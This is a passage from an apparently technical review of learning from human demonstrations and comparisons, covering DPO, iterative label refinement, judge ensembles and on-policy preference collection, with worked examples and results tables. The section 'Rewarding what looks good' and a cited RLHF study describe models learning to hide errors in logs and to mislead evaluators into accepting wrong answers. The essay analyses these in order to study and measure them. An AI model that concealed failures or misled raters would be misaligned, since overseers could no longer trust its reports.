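With the fixed reward model, the score on real tests rose to 0.62 and then collapsed, while the learned score kept rising. The two refitted models received new labels for only a tenth of the programs. These results come from single runs, and the researchers used a weak reward model to make over-optimisation easy to observe.

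Training a model can also make people less accurate at judging its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. RLHF raised human approval without necessarily raising correctness, and evaluators became substantially more likely to accept wrong answers. Models trained on the true reward misled evaluators far less often.

### Rewarding what looks good

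Raters can also make systematic mistakes because they see only part of what happened. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install drivers and then a programming toolkit, and the rater sees only a log.

Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing the toolkit successfully adds 10. A failed attempt costs 5, or 6 if the assistant suppresses the error message. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the toolkit. Suppose the rater thinks these equally likely:

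| What happened | True reward | Reward as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The toolkit installed successfully | 11 | 11 |
| The installation failed and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| The installation failed and the log hides it | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that logs errors earns an average reward of 3.5, and the rater estimates this correctly. An assistant that suppresses errors earns an average of 3.0, but the rater believes it earns 4.5. Training on the rater's comparisons therefore teaches the policy to hide its errors. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the rater makes the same mistake every time. When Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities, the resulting policy suppressed errors as predicted.

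With these numbers, training no longer favours hiding errors if the rater thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a silent log hides a failure. But a rater this suspicious can also steer training away from the best choice. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, for a reward of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure would value stopping at −4.4, so training favours attempting the installation with full logging, which averages −2.5.

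Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if a given outcome looks the same to the rater every time it occurs, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse.

A demonstration avoids this problem, but only if the person giving it can do the task. Someone who installs the software with ordinary logging shows the learner what to do, and nobody has to infer from the log whether it worked.

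### Bad demonstrations and bad comparisons together

On hard tasks, demonstrations may be unreliable as well. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small language model acted as the annotator. They trained one copy on correct answers and had it write demonstrations for new prompts, and they trained another copy to choose between two answers. The annotator models had two or seven billion parameters, and the models they supervised had seven or 70 billion. Two of the four set-ups used school mathematics, one used database queries and one used safe instruction following.

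Fine-tuning the larger model on the small model's flawed demonstrations still helped. In every set-up, the larger model did better than the small one, though much worse than when it learned from correct demonstrations. Further training with DPO on the small model's comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with those of a perfect judge, DPO improved the model, even after fine-tuning on flawed demonstrations. With the unreliable comparisons, a weak drift penalty led to over-optimisation. A strong penalty prevented that but kept the policy too close to the fine-tuned model to correct the mistakes copied from the demonstrations.

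Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the judgments the annotator is most confident about.
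5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the updated dataset.

Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes from the prompts it trained on. Returning to the pretrained model each round allows large changes without a drift penalty.

The table shows accuracy on school mathematics when a two-billion-parameter model supervised a seven-billion-parameter one:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
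|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, comparing samples with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO, with a loss designed for noisy labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also beat DPO in the other three set-ups. The second row uses the same kind of linking comparison, which suggests that refinement's advantage doesn't come from the choice of pairs. The annotator's judgments were still useful, since performance fell in all four set-ups when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with new answers without consulting the annotator.

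Ye and colleagues argue that refinement improves the data as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time, but this is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the demonstrations. If the demonstration is the correct answer in 80% of disagreements, an annotator who is right less than 80% of the time will replace more correct answers than wrong ones.

The researchers then repeated the test with online workers and a 70-billion-parameter model. Workers had one to two minutes to write an answer, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two. Each method used the same 1,000 demonstrations and two rounds of 1,000 comparisons. This time DPO helped, but refinement still did better. DPO improved the model slowly with a strong drift penalty, and quickly with a weak one before levelling off.

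A worker asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described a forest missing from maps. Another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Ye and colleagues observe that the results with people most resembled their simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. Comparing these answers was apparently still fairly easy under time pressure, so the workers could judge answers better than they could write them, which seems not to have been true of the small model. In the second round, the workers chose the model's answers less often, either because those answers had become harder to judge or because they were no longer better.

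### How much depends on DPO

Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. That method and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, but DPO did worse in several of the experiments described earlier, so using a separate reward model might produce a better policy from the same unreliable comparisons.

Systematic errors are different because they are in the comparisons themselves. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO, which learns the same mistaken reward from a rater who sees only the log. The conflict over the drift penalty probably also arises with separate reward models, since they too suffer from over-optimisation. The experiments by Ye and colleagues are therefore better evidence that unreliable comparisons are hard to use than that they lack useful information.

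### Making the judge more accurate

One response is to hire expert raters. By the earlier formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% multiplies the gain by 2.6. There is some support for this from a study by Reddy M and Karmakar, in which two Claude models acted as judges and chose among programs without running them. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the best available score. The stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, which was not statistically significant.

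This doesn't show how much human expertise would help. Experts write better demonstrations as well as compare answers more accurately, so hiring them may not widen the gap between how well people judge answers and how well they write them.

A language model could also help the raters, for instance by pointing out errors. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" contained flaws, so there is room for improvement. Reddy M and Karmakar cite an experiment in which training models to convince a weaker verifier made their reasoning easier for people to check. An assistant could help with partial observation by showing raters what they would otherwise miss, but if it resembles the policy, it may overlook the same errors.

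*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that supervision from a weaker language model can be more effective than human annotation for training a stronger one. Ye and colleagues found that discarding a weak judge's less confident choices can help. Training on only the most confident 15% raised accuracy after one round of DPO from 32% to 36%.

The strongest evidence is for combining several judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver, which weights each judge by its estimated accuracy. Weaver infers that accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree. For example, suppose three judges do better than chance, make independent mistakes, and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If every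 pair agrees 68% of the time, each judge must be right about 80% of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

The researchers drew 100 answers to each question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the results over four benchmarks:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct | Share of a perfect judge's gain |
|---|---|---|
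| First answer | 68.4% | 0% |
| Most common final answer | 72.2% | 16% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% | 100% |

The judges did not each have to be accurate, but they had to make different mistakes. If every judge overrated long answers, Weaver would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give them too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a very difficult mathematics set where few of the sampled answers were correct. All of these questions have definite answers, so the results may not carry over to judging which essay or piece of advice is better.

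### Measuring the margin between judging and writing

Comparisons can teach a policy to write better answers than its annotators do only while the annotators choose better answers than they write. Developers can test this on tasks where they can establish the quality of an answer, for example by running code or by giving specialists several hours per answer. The same annotators would write answers to some prompts and choose among the policy's samples for others, with equal time for each. The margin between choosing and writing is the average quality of the chosen answers minus that of the written ones.

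It is also useful to know how much of the available gain the annotators achieve:

$$\frac{\text{chosen} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}$$

Here each term is the average quality of the answer chosen in that way. In the normal model, this fraction equals $\rho$. Reddy M and Karmakar propose a similar measure that divides the chosen answer's score by the best answer's score, without subtracting the score of a random one. Their measure can be misleading if the policy is already good. If a random answer scores 0.7 and the best scores 1, a judge who chooses at random still gets 0.7 on this measure.

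A judge can be accurate on random pairs and still choose poorly from a large set of answers. In the four-answer example, suppose a judge ranks everything correctly except that it rates *d* no better than *b*, perhaps because the argument in *d* is hard to follow. This error affects only about 1% of random pairs from the original policy. Yet the judge's choice from 100 answers has an average reward of 1.2, compared with 2.75 for a perfect judge and 1.5 for the human writer. The test therefore needs to include many samples per prompt.

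When nobody can establish the correct answer, developers can study easier tasks and limit the raters' time or information, much as Ye and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a rushed rater may not make the same mistakes as one who lacks the ability. Developers also need to repeat the test as the policy changes, because training can produce wrong answers that the same raters find more convincing.

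## Whether more data and stronger models make one source redundant

Under ideal assumptions, unlimited demonstrations and unlimited comparisons would reveal the same reward. Developers have limited amounts of both, so each source may still provide information that the other doesn't. Whether it does can change as models improve, because a stronger policy begins to sample answers that once had to come from a human writer, and a stronger model can write the demonstrations instead of a person.

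### Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves

In the four-answer example, estimating the reward of *c* took about 15,000 comparisons because every sample came from the original policy. If developers instead collect comparisons in rounds, sampling from the latest policy each time, good answers become more common in the data.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this with DPO. In each round, the current policy gives two answers to each prompt in a batch, a judge picks the better one, and DPO fits a new policy to the results. The target is the policy that maximises the true reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original policy.

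Their coverage coefficient, $C$, measures how much less the sampled answers vary than the target policy's answers, in whichever respect the shortfall is worst. If the target gives a proof half the time and the current policy almost never does, $C$ is large, because the comparisons hardly ever show what a proof is worth. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the distance $r$ between the current policy and the target, measured roughly in log-probabilities. From one round to the next, the bound behaves like

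$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per round, $A$ collects the constants, and $C(r)$ is the worst coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still.

They show that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. Suppose it equals that limit, the policy starts at a distance of 5, and each round has just enough comparisons for the first one to bring the distance down to 1:

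| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.007 |

If all the samples came from the original policy, the coefficient would stay at 22,000, and reaching the same final distance would take about 21,000 batches instead of three. Further rounds of the same size would add little, because coverage is already almost perfect and the remaining error depends only on the batch size.

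Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the total number of comparisons needed to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $R$ limits the starting distance and $C$ is the coefficient at that distance. With $R = 5$, $C = 22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives 220 million comparisons from the original policy or 250,000 in rounds.

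Both totals still include $C$. The first round has to draw from the original policy, and the guarantee holds only once the batch size reaches about $C$. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, no method that starts from the original policy can avoid this dependence on $C$. The proofs use a policy that is unlikely to give the best answer even once. On-policy collection therefore makes learning much faster after good answers have started to appear, but it doesn't make the first ones appear sooner.

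Kim and colleagues also prove that $C$ disappears if half of the answers come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance so that the answers vary in every feature that could affect the reward. Two rounds are then enough, however poor the original policy's coverage. Like demonstrations in a linking comparison, the fixed half shows judges answers that the policy would not have given. But designing the fixed distribution requires a list of every possible answer and its features, which nobody has for text. For now, asking someone to write an answer is a more practical way to get one that the policy doesn't sample.

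### How much the new samples helped in practice

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. A reward model of about the same size acted as the judge. One version of DPO made three passes over comparisons of the original model's answers, and the other collected new answers for each of three rounds. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and scores on school mathematics:

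| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% | 75.9% |
| Original model's answers, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% | 76.5% |
| New answers, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% | 76.8% |
| New answers, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% | 77.4% |
| New answers, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% | 77.3% |

New answers helped by about four points with the length correction and about two without it. Mathematics scores barely changed in either version. The training prompts were for general chat, so this did not directly test whether comparisons can lead a policy to new kinds of answer, but it provides no evidence that they did.

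A smaller experiment on summarising Reddit posts had a similar result. With one fixed set of comparisons, DPO stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass, while the version with new samples made large gains over five rounds. That version was also trained on five times as many comparisons, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would have collected the same number of new comparisons from the original policy.

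### When no sampled answer leads to a better one

By the earlier calculation, developers need about three billion draws to find an answer with a probability of one in a billion. Paying people a dollar per comparison to judge these answers in pairs would cost $1.5 billion for a single prompt. A language model's judgments, at a cent each, would still cost $15 million.

Collecting comparisons in rounds can reduce this enormously if parts of the answer are useful separately. Suppose a good answer needs three unusual features, and each appears independently in one sampled answer in 1,000. There are three possibilities:

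- **Each feature helps by itself.** About 4,100 samples give a 95% chance of seeing every feature at least once, in different answers. Training can then make all three more common.
- **Each feature helps only after the previous one is in place.** Developers need three rounds of about 4,100 samples. Judges would have to see each feature more than once to learn its value, but 30 examples of each would still take only about 90,000 samples.
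- **The features help only in combination.** Judges see no improvement in an answer with one or two of them, so developers still need three billion draws.

A proof can be an example of the third kind if its steps are worthless until they fit together. The problem is harder if one feature makes an answer look worse on its own, because training then removes that feature and the full combination becomes rarer. Someone who knows the proof can show all three features in one demonstration.

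Developers could also let the policy drift further by penalizing drift from the latest policy in each round instead of from the original one. Suppose the rare answer has a reward 3 higher than all the others and $\beta = 0.5$. Each round then multiplies its odds by about 400, and after four rounds the exact solution gives that answer 96% of the time. But this assumes that the reward model scores the answer correctly before any judge has seen it. An overrated bad answer would become common just as quickly. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, which uses a moving reference of this kind, and its length-corrected win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

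A stronger model may solve the problem by giving the good answer more often. If the probability rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000, about 30,000 draws are enough. A demonstration would still save effort, though it would no longer be the only practical source of the answer. But developers will want the stronger model to attempt harder problems, on which the best answers may again be one in a billion. Demonstrations can therefore become redundant for a particular prompt while the pipeline still needs them for harder ones.

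### Writers who are weaker than the policy

A demonstration helps fill gaps only if the writer knows a better answer than the policy usually gives. In the four-answer example, the policy trained on the true rewards averages a reward of 2.42, already above the 2 for the writer's best answer.

A writer who is weaker than the policy on average may still write better answers to some prompts. Suppose the quality gap between them is normally distributed across prompts. If the policy is better by one standard deviation on average, the writer gives the better answer to 16% of prompts. If the policy is better by two, this falls to 2.3%, so developers have to buy about 44 demonstrations to get one that is better than the policy's own answer.

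A rater also has to identify the few cases where a much weaker writer's answer is better than the policy's. A rater who ranks 80% of pairs correctly would prefer the writer's answer in about 21 out of every 100 pairs, but that answer would actually be better in fewer than two of those 21. Demonstrations from a much weaker writer are therefore of little use without a very accurate rater, and such a rater could probably improve the policy more efficiently by choosing among the policy's own samples.

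The average can also hide a specific weakness in the policy. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve difficult problems from a reward based only on fixed rules, but tended to mix languages in its answers. In one reproduction, the reward was the sum of a format score of 1 or −1 and an answer score of 2 for a correct final answer, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. Neither score depends on whether the reasoning stays in one language. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added later stages of supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferences to improve the writing.

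Someone who couldn't solve the problems could still demonstrate how to write in one language. Comparisons between the model's own answers could probably have taught the same preference, if some of those answers kept to one language. The developers used both sources, so the example doesn't show which one was necessary.

### Stronger models as demonstrators

If the writer is much better than the policy, demonstrations might make comparisons redundant instead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this when many public datasets still used demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and comparisons from the stronger GPT-4. They trained models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, on the same set of prompts in four ways:

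1. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the rest.
3. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.
4. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the rest.

When the demonstrations came from GPT-3.5, adding GPT-4's comparisons improved every model, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's demonstrations alone did at least as well for every model, and adding comparisons to them brought little or no further benefit. Sharma and colleagues found much the same with Claude in place of GPT-4, and concluded that the comparisons had mostly been making up for weak demonstrations.

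The evaluation should have favoured the comparisons, because the model that made them also judged the final answers, using the same instructions. However, each comparison paired an answer from the teacher with one from the student, which worked better than pairing two student answers. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4's judgments added little beyond its answers, but not how well comparisons would have worked without any teacher's answers.

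Extra demonstrations of the same quality also stopped helping quite early. Fine-tuning Llama 7B on all the prompts was only slightly better than using 10% of them. Replacing GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's made a much larger difference, so the limit was apparently the quality of the demonstrations rather than their number.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer is around the 80th percentile for quality, and the student's is around the 40th. Copying 500,000 of the teacher's answers gives a better policy than training on 500,000 comparisons between the student's own answers, even though the judge uses the true reward. The student hardly ever samples an answer as good as the teacher's, so the judge rarely has a good answer to choose. They note that comparisons could give the better policy if some samples were above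 the 80th percentile. The simulation uses a single batch from the original student, so it leaves out the improvement in coverage that Kim and colleagues study.

Another of their tests suggests that coverage was not the main limit in the real models. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each other's comparisons as well as their own, and measured win rates against an older OpenAI model:

| Model | Trained on Llama's comparisons | Trained on Mistral's comparisons |
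|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the comparisons. This is only moderate evidence against the importance of on-policy samples, because if the pairs were built in the usual way, half of the answers came from the teacher in every case.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their main result to human feedback. They cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at judging them, while people may lack the time or knowledge to write the detailed answers they like to read. GPT-4 may therefore be only slightly better at judging answers than at writing them, or even worse, while a human annotator may be much better at judging. People also usually compare two answers faster than they write one, but a language model may need more computation to compare two answers than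 to write one, because it has to read both first.

### After the strongest teacher

Later work with stronger teachers doesn't settle whether comparisons still help. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on GPT-5.1's answers and then improved it further without judged comparisons, so their result doesn't show that comparisons were needed. Tülu 3's developers used comparisons even though models such as GPT-4o had written most of its demonstrations, which shows that they expected comparisons to help, but not by how much.

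Kim and colleagues show that comparisons can improve a capable model without any answers from a stronger one. Their LLaMA model gained more than 13 points in length-corrected win rate from comparisons between its own answers. The gain might have been smaller if they had first fine-tuned the model on good demonstrations, such as answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI had trained the stronger teacher, GPT-4, with human feedback, so its answers already reflected what people had preferred in earlier comparisons. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a student on these answers, the student could benefit from the earlier comparisons too. New comparisons were close to redundant for the student, but this doesn't mean that developers could have produced the same teacher without comparisons.

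The developers of the strongest model have no better model to copy. They can still fine-tune it on its own best answers, but they need a judge (raters, a reward model or an automatic check) to identify them. If they train on the best of 16 samples, the training data consists of demonstrations, but the information about which answer is best comes from the judge.

Human specialists can still act as stronger teachers on problems where they outperform the model. This fits the exception Lambert makes for some of the hardest reasoning problems. As models improve, fewer people will probably be able to write useful demonstrations for them, and their time will cost more.

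### Pooling two estimates of the same reward

Using both sources can improve a reward model even if they contain the same information, because there is more data. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which trains a single reward model on demonstrations and comparisons. One part of the loss raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's current answers, and the other is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. Training alternates between updating the reward model and the policy.

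For a finite set of possible answers, they work out what the joint fit converges to. With only two answers, the estimated share of the first is

$$\hat p = \frac{|D|}{|D|+|P|}\,\hat p_D + \frac{|P|}{|D|+|P|}\,\hat p_P$$

where $|D|$ and $|P|$ are the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, $\hat p_D$ is the share of demonstrations that give the first answer, and $\hat p_P$ is the share of comparisons that it wins. In one of their examples, the two answers are equally good. The 100 demonstrations are evenly split, but the first answer happens to win six of the ten comparisons. The joint estimate is $56/110 \approx 0.51$, close to the correct value of 0.5. The standard pipeline, which fine-tunes on the demonstrations and then trains on a reward fitted to the comparisons, arrives at 0.60.

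This weighted average is the standard way to combine two measurements of the same quantity. Ten more demonstrations would have reduced the expected error by exactly as much as the ten comparisons did. Under this formula, the two sources are therefore useful together only because neither is large enough, and enough data from either would make the other redundant. With more than two answers, the weights depend on the joint estimate, so it is no longer an exact average of the two separate estimates, but it behaves much like one.

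Averaging the two estimates is a mistake if the sources measure different things. In the four-answer example, combining the two datasets still left *d* in last place. The fix was to remove *d* from the writer's choice set, which no weighting of the two estimates does.

Li and colleagues simulate a similar gap with 50 almost equally good answers. The last few never appear in the 2,000 demonstrations, but each pair of answers is compared 200 times, for 245,000 comparisons in total. The standard pipeline gives the missing answers zero probability, while the joint fit restores them because the demonstrations have less than 1% of the weight. In the four-answer example, the demonstrations outweigh the comparisons because only eight comparisons involve *d*. In both cases, the larger source determines the outcome, whether or not it is correct.

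### What the measured gains from pooling show

To test AIHF on language models with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues used about 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. RewardBench then measured how often each reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly:

| Reward model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
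| Comparisons only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| AIHF | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Reasoning scores account for the whole improvement in the average, and both chat scores fell slightly. The demonstrations may have taught the reward model something about reasoning that the comparisons lacked. But AIHF also had more than four times as many training examples, and additional comparisons on reasoning problems might have had the same effect. A test of whether the sources are complementary would have to measure the mixture against a larger set of comparisons, ideally one so large that adding more no longer helped.

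The trained policies also improved, from an average of 63.2% over six benchmarks with DPO on the comparisons alone to 64.8% with AIHF. A simpler method, which added a fine-tuning loss on the demonstrations to DPO, achieved most of this gain when the demonstrations had a very small weight. It scored 63.5% at a weight of 0.01, 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. This could mean that the demonstrations contained a little useful information, or that the extra loss mainly made training more stable.

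There is also reason to expect comparisons to look useful in this setting, because the demonstrations and comparisons came from models of different strength. Sharma and colleagues list UltraChat among the datasets with answers from GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 ranked the answers in UltraFeedback. A mismatch of this kind explained most of the benefit of comparisons in their own experiments.

Li and colleagues report much larger gains on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons between a language model's answers. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons, and scored the results with a separate reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the standard pipeline averaged 0.71 and AIHF 1.17. With 10,000, the averages were 0.90 and 1.19. But the demonstrations were the preferred answers from 10,000 of the dataset's comparisons, so both sources contained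 the same kind of judgment about the same model's answers. The result suggests that AIHF uses this information better than the standard pipeline, but it is weak evidence about whether demonstrations and comparisons contain different information.

In the simulated robot tasks, the demonstrations did show better behaviour than the comparisons. Li and colleagues took both datasets from an agent at different stages of its training, using the best behaviour for demonstrations and the rest for comparisons. In the Hopper task, the demonstrations had an average true reward of about 3,560, compared with 3,020 for the preferred behaviour in the comparisons and 2,350 for the rejected behaviour. AIHF clearly outperformed the standard pipeline, which did no better than copying the demonstrations.

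This supports using demonstrations when all the compared behaviour is worse than what the demonstrator can do. It doesn't show that demonstrations would still help after new comparisons were collected at that higher level. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and in the LEOPARD experiments, the benefit of combining sources also varied greatly between tasks, so an average gain from pooling is a poor guide to the gain on any particular task.

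### What each source adds in different cases

How useful each source is depends on whether the writer is better than the policy, whether raters judge the policy's answers reliably, and whether the policy ever samples the better answers developers want. Developers can test each of these separately. In the table, "unreliable" means that a rater makes systematic mistakes, which don't average out over many judgments.

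| Writer compared with policy | Rater | Better answers sampled? | What demonstrations add | What comparisons add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Reliable | Yes | Good answers sooner and more cheaply | A ranking of the good answers, including any the writer couldn't produce |
| Better | Reliable | No | The missing answers | A ranking of ordinary answers, and of the missing ones once demonstrations supply them |
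| Better | Unreliable | Yes | The most dependable evidence of what is good | Corrections of obvious mistakes, as in iterative label refinement |
| Better | Unreliable | No | Almost all of the useful information | Very little, and possibly a preference for answers that only look good |
| Worse | Reliable | Yes | Occasional facts or skills that the policy lacks | Almost all of the improvement |
| Worse | Reliable | No | Occasional facts or skills that the policy lacks | Fewer bad answers, until the policy consistently gives its best |
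| Worse | Unreliable | Yes | Very little | Little that developers can trust, although the policy's samples include better answers |
| Worse | Unreliable | No | Very little | Very little |

Different prompts in the same dataset can belong in different rows, and a prompt can move between rows as the policy improves. A difficult problem might start in the second row, where a specialist's answer is the only practical way to show judges a good solution. Once the policy starts to solve the problem itself, the specialist's answers mainly reduce the amount of sampling needed. After the policy overtakes the specialist, further improvement depends on comparisons. If the policy's answers later become too hard for raters to judge, more demonstrations or comparisons will help little until the raters have more time, better tools or an independent way to check the answers.
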